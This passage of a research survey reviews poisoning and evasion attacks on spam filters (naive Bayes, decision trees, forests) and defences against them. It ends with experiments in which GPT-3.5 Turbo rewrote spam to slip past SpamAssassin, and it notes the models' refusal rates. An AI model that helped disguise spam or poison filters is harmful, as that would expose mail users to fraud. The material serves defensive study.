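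The three-word example from the first section shows the effect on naive Bayes. In that example, "refill" occurs in 30 of 100 spam messages and 1 of 100 ham messages. Suppose an attacker gets ten of those 30 spam messages relabelled as ham, and none of the ten contains "meeting" or "invoice". "Refill" now occurs in 20 of 90 spam messages and 11 of 110 ham messages, so its weight falls from +3.40 to +0.80. The score of a message containing "refill" and "invoice" falls from +2.01 to −0.39, so the filter delivers it.

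A false report does more damage than a new message that the filter learns as ham, because it lowers a word's spam count as well as raising its ham count. It would take 18 false reports to make "refill" count as evidence of ham, compared with 42 new ham messages containing only that word.

Bursztein recommends three precautions:

- Limit how much any small group of users or internet addresses can contribute to the training data, for example by giving less weight to each further report from the same user.
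- Run the newly trained filter alongside the old one on the same mail and compare their decisions before switching over.
- Keep a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages that every new filter must classify correctly.

A limit on each user's reports forces the attacker to use more accounts, and Bursztein notes that criminals already trade accounts in bulk to get around other limits. The fixed test set has an advantage over RONI because it measures the combined effect of all the new training mail, while RONI tests one message at a time. The test set could still miss an attack meant to let through a spam campaign whose wording is unlike anything in the set.

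### Label flipping on naive Bayes

Researchers simulate false reports by label flipping, which means changing some of the labels in a training set. Two attacks from 2021, Entropy and K-Medoids, choose which labels to flip so that a naive Bayes filter misses more spam but still classifies legitimate mail correctly. Entropy scores each message with an entropy measure. K-Medoids divides the messages into two clusters and uses a distance to decide which labels to flip, as Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori explain in *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees* (2024).

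Flipping 20% of the labels raised the false negative rate by about 20% on Spambase and on TREC 2006c, a collection of Chinese email. On the TREC 2007 collection, the filter's overall error rate reached nearly 30%. The attacks also reduced the accuracy of decision trees, random forests and several other kinds of classifier.

To change a fifth of the labels in a training set of 10,000 messages, an attacker would have to change 2,000, which is conceivable only at a service that accepts reports from anyone. Li and colleagues designed their mixture-model defence for such training sets, but did not test it with naive Bayes. The attack is little threat to someone who labels their own mail.

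### How one message can change a tree

Poisoning affects decision trees differently from naive Bayes, where a single training message slightly changes the weights of many words. In a tree, a single message usually changes nothing, but it can determine which test the tree uses when two are almost equally good.

Suppose a filter trains on 50 spam and 50 ham messages. Word A occurs in 40 spam and 5 ham messages, and word B occurs in 38 spam and 4 ham messages. The tree splits on A because it leaves the lower average Gini impurity. The table shows what happens if the attacker adds one spam message containing B but not A, or if someone relabels a spam message containing A but not B as ham.

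| Training set | Impurity after splitting on A | Impurity after splitting on B | First test |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Original 100 messages | 0.253 | 0.263 | A |
| One spam message with B but not A added | 0.263 | 0.260 | B |
| One spam message with A but not B relabelled as ham | 0.268 | 0.251 | B |

Either change is enough to replace the first test. Unlike the attacks above, adding the message does not depend on anyone's mistake, because its label is correct. The wrong label has a larger effect because it makes A look worse and B look better at the same time.

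The new tree may be about as accurate as the old one. If the tree stops after one test, splitting on A misclassifies 15 of the original 100 messages (10 spam and 5 ham), and splitting on B misclassifies 16 (12 spam and 4 ham). The attack therefore adds one error overall and reduces false positives from 5 to 4. But it changes the verdict for every message that contains only one of the two words, so a spammer whose advertisement contains A but not B can now get it through. A deeper tree would be less vulnerable, because it would probably test for A next among the messages without B.

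A larger training set does not remove the weakness. With 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages in the same proportions, an attacker needs to add 79 messages (0.8% of the enlarged set) to change the first test. Tests further down the tree depend on fewer messages, so fewer attack messages can change them.

### Measured attacks on forests

There is little evidence on how much damage a deliberate attack can do to a tree-based spam filter. Calzavara and colleagues knew of no earlier poisoning attack designed specifically for decision trees. Many attacks on other classifiers work by calculating how a tiny change to a training example would change the classifier's error. This method does not work for a tree, whose tests stay the same under most small changes and then switch abruptly.

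Their attack, Timber, flips labels instead. The attacker knows the training data, the learning algorithm and its settings. An exhaustive search for the most damaging set of labels is impossible, since there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose 10 labels out of 1,000. Timber therefore chooses one label at a time:

1. Train the forest on the current labels.
2. At each test in each tree, work out which labels could be flipped without changing that test. This requires only the numbers of spam and ham messages on each side of the possible splits.
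3. For each label that the attacker might flip, follow the message down the tree to the first test that would change, and retrain only the part of the tree from there down.
4. Flip the label that reduces accuracy the most, then start again.

In the example with words A and B, relabelling a spam message that contains both words would leave the first test unchanged. Timber would therefore measure the effect by retraining only further down the tree, which takes less computation. On Spambase, this shortened the search from almost seven hours to just over three. A faster version, which accepts the first label flip that does any damage, took 15 minutes.

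Calzavara and colleagues trained random forests on 80% of Spambase and let an attacker flip up to 10% of the training labels, about 368. The attacker flipped only spam labels, so the largest attack relabelled about a quarter of the training spam as ham. They measured the damage with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect filter.

They also tried two defences. The first compares each training message with its nearest neighbours and changes its label if enough of the neighbours have the other label. The second divides the training data into small subsets, trains a separate forest on each and combines their votes. The table gives the F1 scores on Spambase, presumably for the largest attack.

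| Training | Timber | Faster version |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct labels | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Flipped labels, no defence | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Flipped labels, neighbours' labels used | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Flipped labels, separate forests vote | 0.86 | 0.81 |

If precision had stayed at 0.92, an F1 score of 0.70 would mean that the forest blocked only about 57% of the spam. Voting undid more than half of the damage from Timber. But Calzavara and colleagues chose each defence's settings to give the best result, and the attacks did not take the defences into account, so an attacker who planned for them might do more damage.

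The experiment probably exaggerates the danger to a typical filter. Few attackers would know the entire training set, and the forests had at most 15 trees, whereas practical forests often have a hundred or more. Each tree also trained on all the data instead of a random resample, so every flipped label could affect every tree.

### Why studies disagree about random errors

Attackers seem to do much more damage when they choose carefully which labels to flip. Calzavara and colleagues left random label flipping out of their comparison because it did little damage at their attack sizes. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) also found random forests hard to damage. Flipping 5% to 20% of the labels in two collections of small images, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, lowered the forests' accuracy by at most 0.75 percentage points. A linear support vector machine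 lost 2.75 points on MNIST with only 5% flipped.

*On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2022) found that even random label flipping could significantly reduce a random forest's accuracy on tabular data with two classes, as in spam filtering. Changing the features instead of the labels had almost no effect.

Part of the disagreement comes from the size of the attacks. Calzavara and colleagues say that Anisetti and colleagues flipped between 10% and 30% of the labels, and call this unrealistic. The number of classes may also matter. The image collections have ten classes, so random wrong labels can spread over nine others, and the correct class may still be the most common in a leaf. A spam filter has only two classes, so every wrong label supports the same wrong answer. The image results are therefore weak evidence that a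 spam filter would be equally safe.

A spammer would probably prefer to get one campaign through without changing the filter's other decisions, but none of these experiments tests that attack. Calzavara and colleagues say that researchers have hardly studied such attacks on tree ensembles. StingRay, the targeted attack by Suciu and colleagues, succeeded against a random forest, but that forest predicted data breaches, not spam. Timber does not extend easily to boosted trees, because each tree depends on the errors of the earlier ones, so one flipped label can change the whole sequence.

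### Proving that a verdict is safe

Voting can guarantee that a small number of flipped labels won't change a verdict, whichever labels the attacker chooses. Anisetti and colleagues divide the training data among up to 21 forests, with each example going to only one. They assign each example using a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, computed from its features alone. Flipping a label therefore doesn't move the example to another forest, and can change at most one vote. If 16 of 21 forests classify a message as spam, five flipped labels cannot reverse the verdict, because at least 11 votes for spam would remain.

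The guarantee does not cover added messages. Anisetti and colleagues assign the examples to the forests in turn to keep the training sets equal in size, so one extra message could move many others to different forests.

*Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2019) covers attacks that add training examples to a single tree. The defender assumes that up to n examples in the training set came from an attacker but does not know which. The verdict on a message is safe if removing any n or fewer examples and retraining the tree would not change it. There are far too many possible sets of examples to remove to train a tree for each, so the program, Antidote, analyses them all at once. It follows the message down the tree, keeps every test that might be the best one for some removal, and computes the range of possible spam and ham shares at each step.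 If every path ends in the same verdict, Antidote has proved it safe.

In the example with words A and B, the defender has 101 messages after the attacker adds one spam message, and a tree that makes one test. If one message may be poisoned, the defender has to consider both A and B as possible tests. An email that contains only A is classified as spam under one test and ham under the other, so the defender cannot prove that its verdict is safe from poisoning. An email that contains both words is classified as spam under either test. Among the 101 messages, A occurs in 40 spam and 5 ham, and B in 39 spam and 4 ham, so spam would keep its majority in both groups even if any 34 messages were removed.

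Drews and colleagues tested Antidote on images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7. With decision trees of depth two, it proved that 38 of 100 classifications would stay the same despite 64 poisoned examples, about 0.5% of the training set. Each proof covered more than 10¹⁷⁴ possible training sets.

The proof applies to a spammer who can only send new mail. It doesn't cover false reports about messages already in the training set, because undoing a false report means correcting a label, not removing a message. Antidote works with ranges instead of exact values, so it may fail to prove a verdict safe even when no attack could change it, and the other 62 verdicts were therefore not necessarily vulnerable.

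## Test-time attacks on decision trees, 2014 onwards

A spammer who cannot influence a tree's training can still get a message through by changing the results of one or two tests on its path. The following invented tree uses word frequencies, as Spambase does:

1. If "remove" makes up more than 0.5% of the words, the message is spam. Otherwise, go to test 2.
2. If "free" makes up 1% of the words or less, the message is ham. Otherwise, go to test 3.
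3. If "meeting" makes up more than 0.5% of the words, the message is ham. Otherwise, it is spam.

Suppose a 100-word advertisement contains "remove" once, "free" twice and "meeting" not at all. The table shows what happens when the spammer edits it.

| Change to the message | "remove" | "free" | "meeting" | Verdict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| None | 1.00% | 2.00% | 0% | spam |
| Delete "remove" | 0% | 2.02% | 0% | spam |
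| Add "meeting" | 0.99% | 1.98% | 0.99% | spam |
| Replace "remove" with "meeting" | 0% | 2.00% | 1.00% | ham |
| Add "george" 50 times | 0.67% | 1.33% | 0% | spam |
| Add "george" 100 times | 0.50% | 1.00% | 0% | ham |

Replacing one word with another changes two frequencies and gets the message through, with both uses of "free" still in it. Adding or deleting any single word does not, so a spammer who tested words one at a time on this message would find no good ones. Adding "meeting" also helps only messages that reach the third test. In naive Bayes, it would lower every message's score by the same amount. A list of good words that works for one message on a tree may be useless for another.

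The tree never tests "george", so adding that word affects the classification only by lowering the relative frequencies of the other words. If the filter recorded only which words were present, adding untested words would never change the classification.

### Crossing to the next leaf

Xu, Zhan and colleagues (2014), in *An Evasion and Counter-Evasion Study in Malicious Websites Detection*, automated this kind of editing. They attacked decision trees that classify websites as malicious or harmless from 124 features, such as the length of the address and the number of scripts. They assumed that the attacker knows the tree, which is plausible if both sides can collect and train on the same websites.

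The attack follows a malicious website's path through the tree to a leaf, then changes the feature used in the last test so that the website takes the other branch. If that branch leads to further tests, the attack continues from there until the website reaches a harmless leaf. Each change must preserve the results of earlier tests. In one of the paper's examples, a website is classified as malicious because it meets two conditions on the same feature, first that its value is at most 13 and later that it is at most 7. The attack chooses a new value above 7 but no higher than 13, which changes the result of the second test but not the first.

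Xu and colleagues allow only changes that give each feature a possible value and leave the website able to do harm. For example, if an attack needs a script, the number of scripts cannot fall to zero.

Xu and colleagues' defence, proactive training, runs the attack on the defender's own data, trains more trees on the altered websites and combines the trees' classifications by majority vote. It was effective against these attacks, and more rounds of training made it more accurate. They also found that most of the features whose manipulation caused misclassification were not the ones that standard methods rank as most useful for classification, so a defender cannot find a tree's weak points just by looking for its most informative features.

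### Finding the smallest change

Many attacks on other classifiers follow the gradient, which shows how a tiny change to each feature would change the score. This fails on trees, as it does in poisoning, because most small changes have no effect. In the example, lowering "remove" from 1% to 0.6% doesn't change the score, so the gradient doesn't reveal the threshold at 0.5%.

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, replaced the gradient with an exact search. Given a message x, the search finds the altered version x′ that solves

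minimise d(x, x′), subject to the verdict on x′ differing from the verdict on x

The distance d can be the number of features changed, the total amount of change, the square root of the sum of squared changes, or the largest change to any one feature. The number of features changed suits a spammer who can rewrite a few words completely, and the largest change suits one who wants every feature to look normal.

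Kantchelian and colleagues express the problem as a mixed-integer linear program. This is a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables can take only whole-number values, and general-purpose software can solve it. For the three-test tree, let r, f and m equal 1 if "remove", "free" and "meeting" are above their thresholds and 0 if not. Let a, b, c and d mark the leaf that the message reaches: a is the spam leaf after test 1, b the ham leaf after test 2, and c and d the ham and spam leaves after test 3. The original message has r = 1, f = 1 and m = 0, so the program is:

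| Part of the program | Formula |
|---|---|
| Minimise the number of changed features | (1 − r) + (1 − f) + m |
| The message reaches exactly one leaf | a + b + c + d = 1 |
| Test 1 | a = r |
| Test 2 | c + d ≤ f ≤ 1 − b |
| Test 3 | c ≤ m ≤ 1 − d |
| The verdict is ham | a − b − c + d ≤ 0 |

The minimum is 2, and two solutions reach it. Setting r = 0, f = 1 and m = 1 corresponds to replacing "remove" with "meeting". Setting all three variables to 0 corresponds to lowering the frequencies of "remove" and "free".

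In an ensemble, each tree has its own leaf variables, and the last constraint adds up the scores of the leaves reached in all the trees. Trees that make the same test share one variable for it. If two tests use different thresholds for the same word, another constraint keeps them consistent, since a word above 1% must also be above 0.5%.

Even deciding whether any input makes an ensemble give a particular verdict is NP-complete. Kantchelian and colleagues prove this by converting 3-SAT, a logic problem, into an ensemble. Each condition becomes a small tree that scores +1 if the input satisfies it and minus the total number of trees if not. The sum is positive only if the input satisfies every condition, so finding such an input solves the logic problem. This is a worst-case result, and the solver handled the ordinary boosted trees and random forests they tested.

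They also developed a faster search that does not guarantee the smallest change. It repeatedly changes the single feature that moves the score furthest in the right direction, until the verdict changes. To find that feature, it goes through each tree once, recording which leaves the message could reach with only one feature changed, and abandons any branch that would require two. This search can fail on the three-test tree. If both spam leaves have the same score, no single change improves the score, so the search has no basis for choosing its first change.

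The experiments used images of the handwritten digits 2 and 6, not mail. Each image has 784 pixels, and the attacker could change each pixel independently. Kantchelian and colleagues trained seven kinds of classifier on 11,876 images. On 1,990 test images, the ensemble of 1,000 boosted trees made about five errors and the random forest of 80 trees about four, while two linear classifiers made about 30 each. They then searched for the smallest change that would fool each classifier on 100 images that all of them had classified correctly. The two tree ensembles were the easiest to fool by every measure of distance, despite being far more accurate than the linear classifiers.

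Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, ran the same exact attack on their own models of the same two digits. On average, no pixel had to change by more than 6% of the range from black to white to fool the boosted trees, or by more than 4% to fool the random forest. The forest had classified 99.35% of the unaltered images correctly.

### One or two features on Spambase

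Ensembles were also fragile on email data. In *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (2020), Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues trained a random forest of 100 trees on two-thirds of Spambase and attacked it on the rest. The attacker could set one or two of the 57 features to any value. Accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.58 with one feature changed and to 0.18 with two.

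The trees in the forest rely heavily on the same features. In a forest trained on Spambase, 26 of the 57 features account for 90% of the total feature importance, so changing one of the most important can alter many trees' votes.

These figures overstate what a spammer could do, because the attacker could alter ham as well as spam. About 61% of Spambase is ham, so a filter that recognised all the ham would have an accuracy of about 0.61 even if it let every spam message through. The accuracy of 0.18 with two changes implies that at least 54% of the spam got through, even if all the ham was blocked. The figure for one change gives no such minimum, because all the errors could be blocked ham.

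To withstand changes to b features, the defence divides the features at random into 2b + 1 groups and trains one tree on each, so no two of these trees share a feature. Changing b features can then affect at most b of them, a minority. The defence repeats this with new random groups until it has about 100 trees. The next table compares the result with an ordinary forest and with an older method that trains each tree on a random fifth of the features.

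| Filter | Accuracy, unaltered | One feature changed | Two features changed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary random forest | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Random fifth of the features per tree | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Separate groups, b = 1 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.34 |
| Separate groups, b = 2 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Separate groups, b = 5 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.77 |

The filter can still misclassify a message when most trees are unaffected, because some of those trees are wrong to begin with. A few changed votes can overturn a narrow correct majority, which is why accuracy still falls at b = 2 when the attacker changes two features. Using more groups leaves each tree with fewer features, which makes it less accurate. At b = 5 each tree has about five features, and the filter makes more than three times as many errors on unaltered mail as the ordinary forest.

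### Attacks that need only accept-or-block answers

The attackers described so far know the trees. In *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains*, Sethi and Kantardzic (2017) assume an attacker who knows only which features the filter uses and can see whether it accepts a test message. The attacker sends 1,000 test messages, then prepares 2,000 attack messages without further feedback. Sethi and Kantardzic propose two ways to use the test messages.

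The anchor-points attack explores around messages that the filter accepts:

1. Start with one accepted message.
2. Pick an accepted message at random, add random noise to its features and query the result. If the filter accepts it, add it to the collection of anchor points. The more often the filter accepts, the more noise the attacker adds.
3. After the last query, pick two anchor points, add a little noise to each, and choose a random point on the line between them as an attack message.

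In the reverse-engineering attack, the attacker trains a substitute for the filter. The attacker starts with one accepted and one blocked message, finds the midpoint between them, moves a random distance from it at right angles to the line joining them, and queries the new point. Repeating this with other pairs produces examples spread along the boundary between ham and spam. The attacker trains a linear classifier on the filter's answers and can then query this substitute freely without risking detection. The substitute doesn't have to be accurate everywhere, as long as it identifies enough messages the real filter will accept.

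*'Security Theater'* (Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu, 2018) is a shorter paper with the same results. The table shows the share of attack messages that each filter accepted on Spambase, averaged over 30 runs.

| Filter under attack | Anchor points | Reverse engineering |
|---|---:|---:|
| Single decision tree | 8% | 11% |
| Random forest of 50 trees | 99% | 98% |
| Linear support vector machine | 93% | 71% |
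| Support vector machine with a curved boundary | 48% | 84% |
| Nearest neighbours | 93% | 99% |

The abstract of the 2018 paper gives an average evasion rate of over 95% on ten datasets, but that figure is for a linear support vector machine, not a decision tree. Anchor points attacks on the linear model averaged 97.7%, and reverse engineering attacks averaged 91.2%. Averaging the published results for single decision trees over the ten datasets gives 83% for anchor points and 62% for reverse engineering. The tree was easy to evade on most of the datasets, but Spambase was the main exception.

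Sethi and Kantardzic explain that the Spambase tree relied on a few key features, which random changes across all 57 tended to miss. The distribution of the data probably matters too, since most word frequencies in Spambase are close to zero and a few are very high. Noise equal to a tenth of a feature's full range could easily push the frequency of a word like "remove" over a low threshold and cause the tree to classify an accepted message as spam. They suggest that less noise and partial reverse engineering might help the attacker, so the 8% is weak evidence that a single tree is safe.

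The attacks also succeeded against Google's Prediction API, a commercial service that trained a model of undisclosed type on data that customers uploaded. After 1,000 queries, it accepted all the attack messages on Spambase.

A defender could keep a list of known attack messages and block anything similar. In a simulation, this stopped about 45% of later anchor-points attacks on average. It stopped none of the reverse-engineering attacks on eight of the ten datasets, because the substitute lets the attacker produce much more varied messages. However, this variety also meant that fewer attack messages got past some filters in the first place.

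These success rates count any set of feature values that the filter accepts, whether or not they describe spam, so resending a legitimate email would count as a successful attack. The attack does not start from an advertisement and disguise it.

### From feature values back to email

The altered rows of numbers in these experiments may not match any email that a spammer could use. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2021), Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues identify this as a major difference between attacking image classifiers and attacking security software. Changing a pixel always produces another valid image, but changing one instruction in a malicious program may stop it from working. They also point out that a "small change" has no clear meaning for many security features, such as program instructions, which don't differ by degrees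 as shades of brown do.

Spambase has similar problems. Its 48 word frequencies cannot add up to more than 100%. The average run of capital letters cannot be longer than the longest run, which cannot exceed the total number of capital letters. Neither black-box attack enforces these limits, so some of their successes may depend on emails that cannot exist.

Small changes are more realistic. A spammer can lower the frequency of "remove" by replacing it with "unsubscribe", which is not one of the 48 words, without affecting any other word feature or weakening the advertisement. A spammer can also raise "george" to several percent of the words, but the text may then no longer sell anything. A result such as the fall to 0.18 combines easy and hard changes, and nobody can separate them without the original emails.

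The exact search can account for some of these limits. Kantchelian and colleagues show how to add constraints that link features, such as requiring exactly one feature in a group to be present. They left these constraints out of their experiments because they wanted to measure the weakness of the classifiers themselves. A requirement that the message still make sense is harder to express as an inequality.

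*An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) describes an attack that uses gradients to find changes that fool a support vector machine, then translates them into words that a spammer can add to a spam email without changing its purpose. The attacker tries the same words on other filters, including a decision tree, without knowing how those filters work. A decision tree has no gradient, so the attacker calculates the changes on the support vector machine and relies on both classifiers having learned similar signs of legitimate email.

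Hotoğlu and colleagues also cite research in which messages crafted against one filter disrupted decision trees, logistic regression and linear support vector machines. The text-message experiment in *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* also defeated tree ensembles by altering the messages themselves, so these ensembles are not just vulnerable to feature values that no real message could have.

### Training trees to withstand evasion

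The simplest defence is to train on altered messages, as Lowd and Meek did with naive Bayes. Kantchelian and colleagues built this into boosting. Before adding each tree, their method uses the fast search to change up to 28 of the 784 pixels in every training image, making the current trees as wrong as possible. It then trains the next tree on the originals and the altered copies, all correctly labelled. Over 1,000 rounds, this adversarial boosting produced more than 11 million altered images.

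The hardened classifier made about four errors on the 1,990 test images, one fewer than before, although it needed deeper trees. An attacker had to change more pixels to fool it than to fool any of the other classifiers. But it was weaker than the original boosted trees by all three other measures of distance, and small changes spread over many pixels fooled it more easily than before. Its strength against changes to a few pixels is also uncertain, because the exact search was still running after a day. The published figures use the best attack found within an hour, and a better one may exist.

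Chen and colleagues instead change how the tree chooses its tests. For each possible threshold, the training algorithm works out which examples an attacker could move across it. It then assigns those examples, one at a time, to whichever side gives the split a worse score, and compares thresholds by these scores. In an illustration with six training examples, the ordinary threshold classifies all six correctly, but an attacker can move two of them across it, leaving four correct. Another threshold classifies only five correctly, but no example is close enough for an attacker to move across it, so all five remain correct.

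How far an attacker can move an example depends on the cost of the change. Chen and colleagues applied this idea to Twitter spam, using 186,526 malicious tweets and 236,146 harmless ones. Most of their 25 features describe the chain of web addresses behind a link. The researchers put the cost of raising or lowering each feature into one of four categories. Adding hashtags has a low cost, while renting more of the specialised servers that host malicious pages has a high cost, as does controlling where a chain's servers are located. The costs refer to things that spammers have to buy or do, which partly closes the gap between features and real spam.

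They measured robustness with the exact search, adapted to find the lowest-cost successful attack. Every feature is scaled from 0 to 1. Changing a feature by 0.1 costs 0.1 if it is a negligible-cost feature, 0.2 if low-cost and 0.4 if medium-cost, and the attacker cannot change high-cost features. The table compares ordinary boosted trees with two cost-aware models and an earlier method that allows the same change to every feature.

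| Training | Accuracy | False positive rate | Average attack cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 99.38% | 0.89% | 0.010 |
| Cost-aware, model M2 | 96.54% | 4.09% | 0.106 |
| Cost-aware, model M6 | 97.82% | 2.65% | 0.104 |
| Same change for every feature, 3% | 96.59% | 5.49% | 0.080 |
| Same change for every feature, 5% | 94.51% | 7.27% | 0.133 |
| Same change for every feature, 10% | 91.89% | 11.96% | 0.156 |

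Chen and colleagues highlight M2, which makes attacks 10.6 times as expensive. M6 looks like the better choice because it makes them 10.4 times as expensive with far fewer false positives. The older method can raise the cost further, but only by blocking many more harmless tweets.

Even M6 substantially reduces ordinary accuracy. Of the 71,070 harmless tweets in the test set, the ordinarily trained model blocked about 630, M6 about 1,900 and M2 about 2,900. M2 also missed more spam when nobody attacked, about 2.7% compared with 0.3%. An average cost of 0.106 is still small, equivalent to moving a single negligible-cost feature by about a tenth of its range.

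The attacker in this test had the same costs that the defender had assumed when training M2, which favours the defence. Under three other sets of costs, attacks on M2 still cost about seven to nine times as much as attacks on the model from ordinary training, so the result does not depend on guessing the costs exactly. The comparison is also less controlled because the robust models used 150 trees and ordinary training only 30.

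*TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) describes a related way to build trees. According to Chen and colleagues, the method gives the attacker a set of permitted changes, each of which uses part of a fixed budget. At each step, the algorithm keeps the test that does best when the attacker responds. On three public datasets, the resulting ensembles were accurate and barely affected by the attacks. However, the algorithm is slow because it has to consider many combinations of changes.

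In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) compared robust training methods on six datasets, including malware and payment fraud but not spam. They allowed each method 48 hours per dataset for training, tuning and checking the result. TREANT mostly failed to finish on the three largest datasets, even after these were cut to 10,000 examples. Two kinds of robust random forest gave the best trade-off between accuracy under attack and training time. Gerlach and colleagues also note that robust models typically remain less accurate on unaltered data.

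They checked the models with the exact search from 2016, whose running time rose steeply with the depth and number of trees. On the larger and more complex datasets, forests with deeper trees could be fooled by smaller changes. Adding trees made little difference once there were enough of them, so a larger forest will not necessarily make a spam filter safer.

*Robust Ensemble of Selectively Strengthened and Augmented Predictors* (2026) still cites the 2016 results as evidence that random forests and boosted trees are highly vulnerable. It also lists newer attacks that need much less information. RayS, for example, uses only the classifier's predicted labels and finds the decision boundary by searching a limited set of directions, so it needs neither a gradient nor access to the trees.

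## Spam rewritten by language models, 2024 to 2026

Spammers used to need a list of good words, a supply of test messages or a copy of the filter to disguise their mail well. A large language model, a program trained to produce text, can disguise it without any of these. When asked to make an advertisement sound less like spam, it replaces the telltale words and rewrites the offer in fluent, ordinary prose in one step. Like adding good words, this is an exploratory attack.

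In the three-word filter from the first section, adding "invoice" to a message containing "refill" does not get it delivered. If a language model writes "your next supply" instead of "refill" and mentions an invoice, the message scores −1.39 and is delivered, provided the filter has no weights for the other words. Similarly, no single-word edit got the advertisement past the three-test decision tree, but a rewrite that happens to drop both "remove" and "free" would.

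The idea of replacing words predates language models. *Exploiting Redundancy in Natural Language to Penetrate Bayesian Spam Filters* (Karlberger, Bayler and colleagues, 2007) proposed attacking such filters with synonyms. A language model can also change the sentences around the words. With either method, defences designed against padding help little once the spam-like words are gone.

### Bayesian learners in current mail systems

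SpamAssassin, whose version 4.0.2 came out in August 2025, still includes a Bayesian learner among its many tests. A message usually has to trigger several tests before its total score passes the spam threshold. Rspamd, another open-source filter for mail servers, also combines a Bayesian learner with other checks.

SpamAssassin's other tests include:

- hand-written patterns for the headers and the body
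- blocklists of sending servers, and of web addresses that appear in spam
- fuzzy checksums, which recognise near-copies of known bulk messages
- SPF and DKIM, which check whether a server may send mail for a domain and whether the domain signed the message

Rewriting the body of a spam message can defeat rules that match body text and remove much of the evidence a trained classifier uses. It can also defeat checksums if the spammer words each copy differently. But rewriting does not change the sending server, the domain or the links, so an experiment that gives a filter only the text overstates how much spam would reach an inbox.

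### Rewritten spam against SpamAssassin

Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, measured how much difference the headers make. They sent 2,399 spam messages from SpamAssassin's public collection to a test mail server running SpamAssassin with default settings. One set kept its original headers, apart from anonymised addresses and a current date. The other kept only basic fields such as the sender, date and subject.

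Josten and Weis then gave the messages that SpamAssassin had caught to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They instructed it to make each message less aggressive, remove spam-like words and phrasing, and keep every link. The model changed only the body and received no feedback from the filter. For comparison, they also tried a simple replacement attack, which swapped words on a list of more than 750 spam-like terms for milder alternatives.

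| | Original headers | Minimal headers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spam sent | 2,361 | 2,091 |
| Passed without any rewriting | 904 (38.3%) | 1,902 (91.0%) |
| Rewritten messages sent | 1,135 | 137 |
| Passed after rewriting | 107 (9.4%) | 101 (73.7%) |
| Passed after simple word replacement | 6 of 1,457 (0.4%) | 0 of 189 |

The 73.7% in the paper's abstract therefore comes from 137 messages with most of their headers removed. With the headers intact, more than nine in ten rewritten messages were still caught. Josten and Weis also report that 95.8% of all the spam with minimal headers passed either before or after rewriting. Of those 2,003 messages, 1,902 had passed before any rewriting.

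Rewriting still did far better than replacing listed words. The list came from a website's advice on words to avoid, and those words may not have affected SpamAssassin's scores. A language model changes whole sentences, so it can remove signs of spam that aren't on any word list.

SpamAssassin's Bayesian learner needs examples before it can contribute, and Josten and Weis do not report training it, so their experiment may mainly have tested the hand-written rules. A learner trained on a recipient's own mail might have done better, as one did in Meyer's 2004 test with common words.

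The 9.4% could also be too high or too low for current mail. The spam was almost 20 years old, and its headers may contain signs of forgery that a careful spammer would now avoid. But a test server that receives old spam with anonymised addresses cannot make full use of sender checks and blocklists. Josten and Weis acknowledged that the age of the collection may have affected the results, and planned to test carefully configured installations later.

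The attack cost about 0.17 cents per message. In an automated comparison, the rewritten texts scored an average of about 0.8 for similarity in meaning to the originals, where 1 means identical, but nobody tested whether recipients would still respond to the offer. The main obstacle was that GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about a fifth of the requests. The newer GPT-4o refused nearly 95%.

### Neural filters for email

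Hotoğlu and colleagues compared generated text with smaller changes to email. All six of their filters were neural networks, not naive Bayes or decision trees. They included an LSTM, which reads words in sequence, and DistilBERT, a compact language model trained first on general text and then to recognise spam.

The next table gives each filter's accuracy on the Enron-Spam collection. For the word and character attacks, Hotoğlu and colleagues chose 3% of the words by querying the LSTM for each word's spam score. They then deleted those words, replaced them with synonyms, or lengthened each by 30% by inserting random letters. The last column uses 500 spam and 500 ham messages that GPT-3.5 wrote from scratch.

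| Filter | Unaltered | Words deleted | Synonyms | Letters inserted | Generated messages |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| LSTM | 98.6% | 65.4% | 96.3% | 64.4% | 45.6% |
| Dense network | 98.4% | 79.6% | 96.8% | 79.4% | 32.2% |
| Convolutional network | 98.9% | 77.6% | 97.1% | 77.1% | 39.5% |
| LSTM with attention | 99.1% | 80.5% | 97.4% | 79.9% | 39.8% |
| Transformer | 97.2% | 85.7% | 96.6% | 85.4% | 39.6% |
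| DistilBERT | 97.3% | 81.3% | 93.8% | 63.7% | 71.0% |

Replacing words with synonyms had little effect in Hotoğlu and colleagues' tests, partly because many of the chosen words had no synonyms. Adding a legitimate sentence to spam left five of the six filters at least 91% accurate. Adding a spam sentence to ham did more damage, lowering the transformer's accuracy to 56%, but a spammer normally cannot edit other people's legitimate mail.

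On the generated messages, five of the filters did worse than guessing, though they may have done so by blocking legitimate mail rather than by letting spam through. Only the accuracy figures are safe to use, because the paper is unclear about which class its recall figures describe. According to the published recall, the LSTM caught only 28 of the 500 generated spam messages. But the paper's explanation of the word attacks implies that the classes are swapped in these figures, in which case the LSTM caught 428 spam messages and blocked 472 legitimate ones.

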